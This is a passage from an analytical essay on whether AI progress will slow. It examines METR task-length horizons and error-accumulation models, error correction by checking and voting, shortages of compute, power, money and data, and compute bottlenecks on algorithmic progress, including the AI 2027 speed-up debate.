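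One possible explanation is that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where $s$ sets the timescale. The hazard rate is constant if $k = 1$ and falls over time if $k$ is below 1. The ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon becomes $0.32^{1/k}$, which is 0.15 when $k = 0.6$. Hamilton found $k$ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, with no sign that larger models had lower values. This would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets past the early stages, and that this effect is stronger in people, perhaps because they are better at correcting errors. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his constant hazard rate was probably wrong.

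But a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard never falls within any task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 30 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The combined 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 11 minutes, because at that length the agent completes nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. To succeed 80% of the time, it must also complete many of the hard tasks, which limits the 80% horizon to about 22 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.16, although each task has a constant hazard rate. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

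In this example the combined 99% horizon is under a minute, but on the easy tasks alone it is 26 minutes. A user who can tell which tasks are easy could rely on the agent for much longer tasks than the combined horizon would allow.

Running the same task several times helps distinguish the explanations. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Much of the failure therefore comes from tasks a model consistently can't do, and less from bad luck on tasks it can.

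A sharper test compares the ordinary 50% horizon with the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four. With a constant hazard rate, four successes out of four at one task are exactly as likely as one success at a task four times as long. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, so the four-out-of-four horizon should be a quarter of the ordinary one. If hazards fell during tasks, it should be even shorter. In another analysis that Zhao cites, by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

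That doesn't support a falling hazard and hints at a rising one. Zhao's estimates also suggest a rising hazard for the five strongest models on the older tasks. But on METR's newer set, the result disappears if Zhao includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. If longer tasks are harder per minute, that could look like a rising hazard. The low ratios are good evidence that tasks differ in difficulty, but they don't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

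The uncertainty is much greater at 99%. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at very high reliability could take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR's newer set has 228. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and partly because a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For example, even a perfect agent couldn't score 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

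### Why small gains in accuracy matter

The formula behind LeCun's pessimism also has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around to ask how many steps a system can take before its chance of success falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising a system's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to its score on a test of single steps, but raises the number of steps it can complete half the time from 69 to 693. Scores on short questions could therefore flatten while the length of tasks it can finish kept growing exponentially.

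To test whether models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required almost no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. But the chance of still being correct fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though smaller ones could already do a single step.

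Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The model made more mistakes at turn 100 when more of those earlier answers were wrong. Models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Making models larger didn't solve this. These models did worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because one mistake made the next more likely.

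Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add at most six, while GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude 4 Sonnet's to 99.95%, so GPT-5 could complete a task five times as long with per-step accuracy only 0.04 percentage points higher.

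Although that difference is small in percentage points, errors had to become five times rarer, from about one in 1,900 steps to one in 9,800. The task length grew by the same factor. If the error rate stopped falling, the task length would stop growing too, but a test of adding up numbers can't show whether that will happen in real work. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient. Their scoring also gave no credit for going back and fixing a mistake.

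### When error correction removes the limit

If an agent catches and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes, only the rest can ruin the task, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

If an AI makes a mistake on 1% of steps, its chance of completing a 1,000-step task is 0.004%. Repairing 99% of those mistakes raises the chance to 90%, but for a 10,000-step task it falls to 37%. Repair makes the limit on task length a hundred times higher but doesn't remove it, because a fixed share of mistakes remains unrepaired.

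Checking removes the limit on task length only if the share of mistakes that go uncaught keeps shrinking as tasks get longer. This can take few extra checks if the checks are independent. Suppose each check catches 90% of the mistakes that earlier checks missed. Two checks let 1% through and four let 0.01% through, so a task that is a hundred times longer needs only two more checks per step.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, achieved something similar by voting. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Their version had 20 discs and took 1,048,575 moves. Each move went to a separate agent that saw only what it needed for that move. The system collected answers until one led every other by $k$ votes, and it discarded malformed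 answers, which are often a sign of faulty reasoning. The system made every move correctly, using fairly small models without extended reasoning.

If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a required lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million votes, which gives roughly a 99% chance of getting all million moves right. Voting corrects random errors this way, but it reinforces consistent ones. With $p = 0.4$, the right answer wins only 16% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further.

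Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle, and they divided it into steps for the system. Most real projects don't come divided into small steps with one right answer each. Voting on whole tasks is less promising, because METR's data suggest that when one attempt at a task fails, other attempts tend to fail too. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote among complete answers let models finish only slightly longer tasks.

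The result still disproves the strong form of LeCun's claim, since a system built from language models with persistent error rates completed a million steps. Whether it required the "major redesign" he had in mind depends partly on what that phrase means. The models still wrote one token after another, but the system divided and checked their work in a new way.

A mistake can be corrected only if someone or something notices it while it can still be undone. This is often possible with code, because an agent can run a program, see that a test fails and try again. Miranda gives the example of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs and rejects invalid steps. But a test catches only the mistakes it covers. Other mistakes are easy to notice but hard to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential message to the wrong person.

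The limit is most likely to persist where nobody can check a result until much later. An agent that chooses a poor research question may carry out every later step correctly and still produce nothing useful. More checking of those steps wouldn't help, and the same model might repeat its misjudgement if asked whether the question was good. METR's original paper found that agents struggled in messier settings without clear feedback, even though newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake.

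METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays some of the findings. Models asked to design new tests for AI systems produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the view that progress is slower where success is hard to verify, but they don't show that accumulated errors are the cause. Scoring an argument can be a short task, so a model may fail at it just because its judgement is poor.

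### Is 50% too low a bar?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the excitement over Mythos Preview's time horizon in May 2026. The headline figure requires only a 50% success rate, and he considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI. He pointed out that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%, and that recent gains probably owe much to tools such as code interpreters and formal verification, which work best in programming and mathematics.

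He is right that we can learn little from a 50% horizon about whether an agent can work alone, but an agent that fails half the time can still be useful. If it does a day's work and a person can check the result in ten minutes, throwing away half the results is a small loss. If checking takes as long as doing the work, or a failure would harm someone, a 50% success rate is close to useless.

The 80% horizon seemed to stagnate for a while but has since grown, which suggests that progress at 50% wasn't hiding a lack of progress in reliability. When Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% in late 2025, The Decoder noted that its 27 minutes at 80% were about the same as for older models. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes the following spring, nearly seven times as long. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, so the exact factor is uncertain, but the increase is too large to dismiss. Mythos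 Preview could do longer tasks 80% of the time than GPT-5 could do half the time nine months earlier. According to Blockchain.News, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon already matched the median forecast for the end of 2026.

The longer record also shows the 50% and 80% horizons growing at similar speeds. In METR's original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. Marcus himself described the 80% curve as having the same general shape at a lower level. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess, but an 80% success rate still allows one failure in five, so the 80% trend can't rule out a small remaining error rate that would make 99% much harder to reach.

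His doubts about work outside tidy software tasks are better supported. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Error correction has to catch such mistakes, and in these cases the agents had missed them.

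## Which inputs could run short, and can others replace them?

Catching mistakes takes compute, whether an agent tests its own code or many agents vote on every move. Training a better model takes far more compute, along with electricity, money and data. Some of these inputs are much harder to replace than others, and the scarce-input argument is stronger for those.

### Chips and data centres

Larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how lead time, the time between planning a new model and deploying it, varies with spending.

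| What the laboratory has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

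Overall, each tenfold rise in a laboratory's compute stock adds about a year to lead times. Investors don't know what the extra compute will earn, so they would rather pay for one expansion and see the returns before deciding on the next than commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. As lead times grow, they wait longer to see the returns from each expansion.

Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The delay is this long because the extra time accumulates over successive rounds of investment. Suppose that each round multiplies the stock of compute by 2.2, that the first round takes a year, and that each later round takes about four months longer than the one before. Reaching a trillion dollars would then take 5.3 rounds, or 9.3 years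 in total, ending in late 2034.

The date is sensitive to how fast lead times grow. Epoch AI concedes that they might grow by only four months per tenfold step, which would make the date early 2032. Construction times also vary widely. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, but Meta's Hyperion, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years.

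Chip production is harder to speed up. According to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips. It produced one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, but an investment of $300 billion might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. Having enough chips also doesn't guarantee they will be fully used. Genewein and colleagues warn that large systems can spend more and more of their time moving data between chips, which reduces the return on each one.

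The slowdown in the total stock of compute would affect the largest models later, because a laboratory can give a bigger share of its compute to training. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, a period that should be ending around now.

### Electricity

AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Quartz compares to New York state's peak demand. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI assumes two to three years for AI projects, because companies with so much at stake may overcome some of the usual delays. They can also reopen closed plants, as at Three Mile Island.

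Bengio and colleagues expected no hard energy limit on the largest training runs before 2030, but each run uses only a fraction of the industry's power. If the industry's total power capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as spending has, it would reach nearly a hundred times New York's peak demand by the end of 2030, which is hard to imagine. Before then, either spending will have to grow more slowly or each dollar's worth of chips will have to use much less power.

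Local opposition could make the limit arrive sooner. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, so these votes are more likely to delay construction and raise its cost than to stop it.

### Money

Predictions of a spending limit have a poor record so far. Companies have since announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which Ramani and Wang's analyst had called impractical. Investors and chip makers also reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, but nobody has yet shown that they were wrong to doubt spending in the trillions.

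Hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion. Investors would need some evidence that it would be profitable. AI100, a Stanford project that convenes experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report in November 2026. Constantin quotes the report's verdict that AI is "not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' revenue was rising at historically fast rates. Both can be true because AI companies earn revenue when customers buy their products, even though those customers are still waiting for the benefit and may stop buying if it doesn't come.

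In a spot poll at an AI summit, reported by Newcomer, 80% of respondents thought AI was in a bubble that was likely to deflate the following year or later. A poll of conference guests is weak evidence about timing, but it shows that people in the industry also have doubts about the spending.

Even if spending froze for years and the best models improved slowly, AI would still become cheaper and spread more widely. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms would keep cutting the compute cost of a fixed workload by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold rate, a task that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

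### Training data

Models can use new text faster than people write it. Genewein and colleagues call this the data wall and cite an estimate that developers could hit it this decade. Images and video may last longer, but people don't produce those fast enough either.

Experts disagree about how close a data shortage is. According to Constantin, the AI100 panel thinks new, high-quality data for scaling is already running short. BestHub's summary of Stanford's AI Index says a shortage isn't imminent.

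Developers could replace some human text with synthetic data, which is text that models write. Training repeatedly on a model's own unfiltered output can make later models stagnate or get worse. Mixing synthetic and real data works better. BestHub reports that mixing them can speed up training five- to tenfold, though purely synthetic data can't yet replace real data in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

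Filtering helps most where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model can produce many mathematical solutions, a program can discard those that fail a check, and the next model can train on the rest. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours by learning from games against itself. Developers now build many simulated environments where models learn from their own attempts in a similar way. These methods use compute to produce training data, so for checkable tasks a data shortage becomes partly a compute shortage.

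Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* covers the dispute about everything else. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to find ways of learning from much less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that this is possible. If an AI used an efficient learning method to master many digital subjects, a small amount of human data might be enough to confirm that the method also worked elsewhere. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on external data, and Davidson thinks the market "will find a way".

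Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because skills such as choosing good experiments and running huge computing clusters depend on knowledge that people have never written down. He suspects that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would first need months of recordings, then more time to learn how to use them. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers, says that a shortage of human experts already limits his work. For instance, building environments that teach models to resist attacks takes people who are very good at attacking models, and few of them are available to hire.

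In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) offer a useful way to reconcile the two sides. They argue that models can write as much text as anyone wants, but independent confirmation that the text is true is scarce. They suggest getting this confirmation from commercial transactions, such as when a payment clears or a shipment arrives. Both work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, so their preferred solution suits their employer. They propose experiments that could prove them wrong, but don't report any results.

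Their distinction fits what has happened so far. The shortage of human text hasn't stopped progress in mathematics and programming, where machines can check many of the answers. Reed's argument is more convincing for work whose results take months or years to appear. But he expects these frictions to add several years to a rapid takeoff, which would delay progress without capping it.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

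Training on checkable tasks usually means reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, often built on synthetic tasks of this kind, have started to use as much compute as pre-training, or more.

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model, argued in October 2025 that this kind of training scales poorly. His main evidence was two charts OpenAI had published of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think about each answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore achieved about as much as a threefold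 increase in thinking time.

Ord then compared this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the last. He cited two estimates that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. By his rule, getting the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

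Developers hadn't noticed the expense because they had started from almost nothing. If pre-training costs $P$ and reinforcement learning costs a fraction $r$ of that, training costs

$$P(1+r)$$

in total. Raising $r$ from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the whole process only 9% more expensive. Raising it from 1 to 10 makes it 5.5 times as expensive, for the same improvement. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached $r = 1$ in July 2025. Another millionfold increase from there would take five years of the world's electricity. Ord thought that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, and that cheap gains would then end.

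His arithmetic is sound, but the slope comes mostly from one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, though he found similar results when he compared o3 with o1 and GPT-5 with o3. More seriously, the slope describes particular training methods, and better tasks or algorithms could produce larger gains from the same compute. Models have kept improving since he wrote, but we can't tell from total scores how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

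Letting models think longer is still a possible substitute, and the AI100 panel expects developers to rely on it more. Ord objects that developers pay for longer thinking every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training once. In one of his examples, a model needed 30 times as much compute per answer. But Genewein and colleagues cite price drops of five- to tenfold a year for a fixed level of performance, which would offset a 30-fold increase in about one and a half to two years.

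Ord also doubts that giving a model more time makes it more intelligent. That doubt is reasonable for a single model, but developers can train the next model on the best answers the current one found by thinking for longer, much as AlphaZero trained on the moves it found through search. If this works outside games and checkable tasks, later models will keep some of the benefit of longer thinking without needing the extra time.

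### Why shortages need not multiply

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If a shortage cuts physical compute growth to twofold a year, effective compute still grows sixfold.

Capabilities have tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, so the fair comparison is between logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 15} \approx 0.66$$

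Progress would therefore be about a third slower, so a tenfold increase in effective compute would take 15 months instead of 10. If physical compute stopped growing, algorithmic improvements alone would deliver the same increase in about 25 months.

In the conjunctive argument, a failed step multiplies the whole product by zero, whereas an input that stops growing multiplies annual growth by one. The chips a laboratory already owns keep working, and researchers can find better uses for them. Several shortages at once would slow progress more than one would, but their effects would add rather than multiply on a logarithmic scale.

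This reasoning holds only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute runs short, and there is good reason to doubt that they would.

### When a compute shortage also slows algorithms

Researchers need experiments to find better algorithms, and experiments need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this connection. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $E$ the compute available for experiments:

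$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help; both are positive. If $E$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons.

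This makes the shortage in the earlier example considerably worse. If fivefold growth in compute triples algorithmic efficiency, twofold growth raises it only 1.6-fold.

| Annual growth in compute | Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Annual growth in effective compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 10 months |
| 2-fold | 3-fold (unaffected) | 6-fold | 15 months |
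| 2-fold | 1.6-fold (also slows) | 3.2-fold | 24 months |

The shortage now cuts progress by 57% instead of a third. But even in this model, if compute for experiments stopped growing, $A^{\beta}$ would rise linearly. Algorithms would keep improving without limit, but at an ever lower percentage rate.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth then stayed at its 2029–2030 rate. Their model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if the trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is longer, at seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the progress towards it happens while compute is growing slowly.

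To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models. Within each family, training compute varies but the algorithms stay much the same. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, across about four orders of magnitude. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest versions, though less after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used the compute. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

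This supports the link between training compute and time horizons, but it doesn't test whether experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress. The historical data can't settle that either, because compute and research staff both grew during those years and either could explain the steady growth in time horizons. The model deliberately leaves out research labour, so it can't capture the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a milder effect, in which compute limits slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and extra investment in algorithms makes up part of the loss.

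The baseline also went out of date quickly. METR measured a time horizon of 39 minutes for o1. If that had doubled every 218 days, it would have reached about three hours by spring 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, although on a newer set of tasks. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, growth at that speed would require compute to have grown about twice as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. If compute didn't grow that fast, developers must have found ways to get more from each unit of it, and the forecast's starting point is probably too pessimistic. The forecast could still be right that a compute slowdown would cause a long delay.

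*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides better evidence for the link, finding that most efficiency gains depend on the scale at which developers use them. The combined evidence suggests that a compute shortage would slow AI progress more than the simple multiplication implies. How much more depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

### Limits on today's methods and limits on any method

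Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they describe as AI more capable than large organisations of people. Most could also affect progress towards human-level AI. They don't claim to know which will be serious obstacles. The last column of the table below separates limits on today's methods from limits that might also apply to new ones.

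| Friction | Possible way round it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Too little high-quality data | Synthetic data, simulations, methods that need less data | Today's methods |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more construction | The pace of any method that needs more and more compute |
| Large neural networks aren't enough | Additions to current methods, or new ones | Today's methods |
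| Research gets harder | AI systems that do research | The pace of any method |
| AI can't form truly new concepts | Groups of AI systems, learning from interaction with the world | Today's methods |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman ability quickly and well | AI that helps to evaluate AI | Any method that improves through feedback |
| People deliberately slow AI down | Economic and international competition may override this | What people choose to build |

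Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that today's methods won't reach human-level AI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They think these additions might be enough, without a complete change of approach. If so, a limit on pre-training alone would have little effect on AI as a whole.

Difficulty developing new concepts is the friction that comes closest to a true ceiling on today's approach. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as they use now, but with only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model would work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Current models may have inherited their concepts from people without being able to develop new ones. Recent mathematical results from AI don't settle this hypothesis,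 because a new proof may only combine existing ideas. Even if the hypothesis is true, many fast AI systems working together might achieve far more than any one of them.

The AI100 report also distinguishes the limits of one method from the limits of the whole field. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among its main conclusions that scaling is running into data and compute constraints, which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and more compute at the time of use. The report also concludes that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did, if the current pace continues. The panel expects AI to keep improving as smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning take over from scaling, which Constantin's headline describes as "running out of road".

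Research getting harder is a problem for every method. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. If AI could do the work and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the same money would pay for 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. They could think of experiments much faster than people can, but they would still have to wait for the chemical reactions in those experiments to finish.

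## Can the slowest part of AI research hold back the rest?

When AI speeds up most of a research project, the parts it can't speed up take a growing share of the time. Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out the gains from adding processors to a computer, gives the overall effect. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

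$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose AI does 90% of the work in AI research ten times faster. The other 10% takes as long as before, so research as a whole goes 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only 10 times faster. If AI could do 99% of the work instantly, research would go 100 times faster.

### Newman's objection to AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research and soon produces superintelligence. AI 2027 estimates how long each stage would take people working without AI or extra compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

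| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI when the stage begins |
|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times |
| From there to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times |

The three stages add up to 117 years of work, but with the speed-ups in the table they would take less than two years. If research could never go more than 100 times faster, the total would rise only to 2.4 years, but with a limit of 10 times it would rise to 12 years.

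In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025) doubted that speed-ups this large were possible. AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, as well as running experiments, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. Newman noted that Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

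The scenario had already addressed this objection. Even if researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI can't speed that up, progress could still more than double if AI is much better at choosing which experiments to run. This reply has some merit because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of slow work, whereas a laboratory that needs half as many experiments spends half as long on them. But Newman answered that better choices can't make up for every slow activity, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

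Newman partly changed his mind after readers explained how AI 2027 defines its milestones. A system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it is good enough at every task that would otherwise hold research back. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But the broader definition also makes the milestones harder to reach, so he considered raising his estimates of how long they would take. He still doubted that AI could speed up research so much with roughly fixed supplies of compute, human data and experts.

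One commenter thought that better judgement and perfect execution could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. He guessed that the median employee of an AI company is about ten times worse at using compute than the best one, and that AI might exceed the best by twice that gap. The estimate for AI extrapolates from his guess about people to a range of ability that nobody has observed.

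### How much could unlimited researchers do with fixed compute?

Economists have a more flexible formula than Amdahl's, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For AI research, it reads

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $Y$ is the speed of algorithmic progress, $K$ is compute for research, $L$ is research labour (human and AI), and $\alpha$ is the weight of compute. The exponent $\rho$ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At $\rho = 1$ they are perfect replacements. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula approaches $K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$ (known as Cobb–Douglas), where extra labour always helps but each addition helps less. Below zero, the inputs are complementary. Amdahl's law is the case $\rho = -1$, with the part that can't go faster as $\alpha$.

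To find the greatest possible speed-up, set today's compute, labour and speed all to 1, then keep compute fixed while labour grows without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero, which leaves

$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\rho}$$

With equal weights ($\alpha = 0.5$), this is $2^{-1/\rho}$. The last column below applies each limit to AI 2027's 117 years of work. This is generous, since it assumes research runs at the limit whenever the scenario's speed is higher.

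| $\rho$ | Maximum speed-up | Time for the 117 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 102 times | 2.4 years |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 4.4 years |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 21 years |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 29 years |
| −1 | 2 times | 59 years |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about $\rho$. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had cited a figure from US manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4. If that value applied to AI research, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make algorithms improve only about six times faster.

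The maximum depends quite a lot on the weight $\alpha$, which Davidson calls less important and sets to 0.5 throughout. Raising compute's weight from 0.5 to two-thirds lowers the maximum at $\rho = -0.2$ from 32 to 7.6. A weight of two-thirds is plausible, because Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that about two-thirds of research spending at leading laboratories goes on compute. If a laboratory spends efficiently, compute's share of spending should equal its weight at today's mix of inputs.

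When inputs are complementary, the formula implies that cutting labour slows progress by more than increasing it by the same factor speeds progress up. At $\rho = -0.2$ and equal weights, a hundredfold cut in labour makes progress 17 times slower, but a hundredfold increase makes it only 6 times faster. This asymmetry weakens an argument from the discussion of Newman's follow-up. A commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's compute but only 300 employees, all of ordinary ability and working 100 times slower. The company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, and the commenter argued that anyone who agrees should also expect large gains from faster and better researchers.

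### Why the estimates of ρ conflict

The most direct attempt to measure $\rho$ for AI research produced two contradictory results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If laboratories responded by buying far more compute per researcher, that would suggest compute can replace labour.

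They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which shows how strongly the mix of inputs responds to their relative price. A value below 1 means the inputs are complementary. Their simpler model gave $\sigma = 2.58$, or $\rho \approx 0.61$. If that estimate is right, compute and labour replace each other so easily that fixed compute would not set a maximum speed for research.

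The second model replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the scale of its largest AI models. The largest AI models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. This gave an estimate of $\sigma = -0.10$, which is below the theoretical minimum of zero but statistically indistinguishable from it. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

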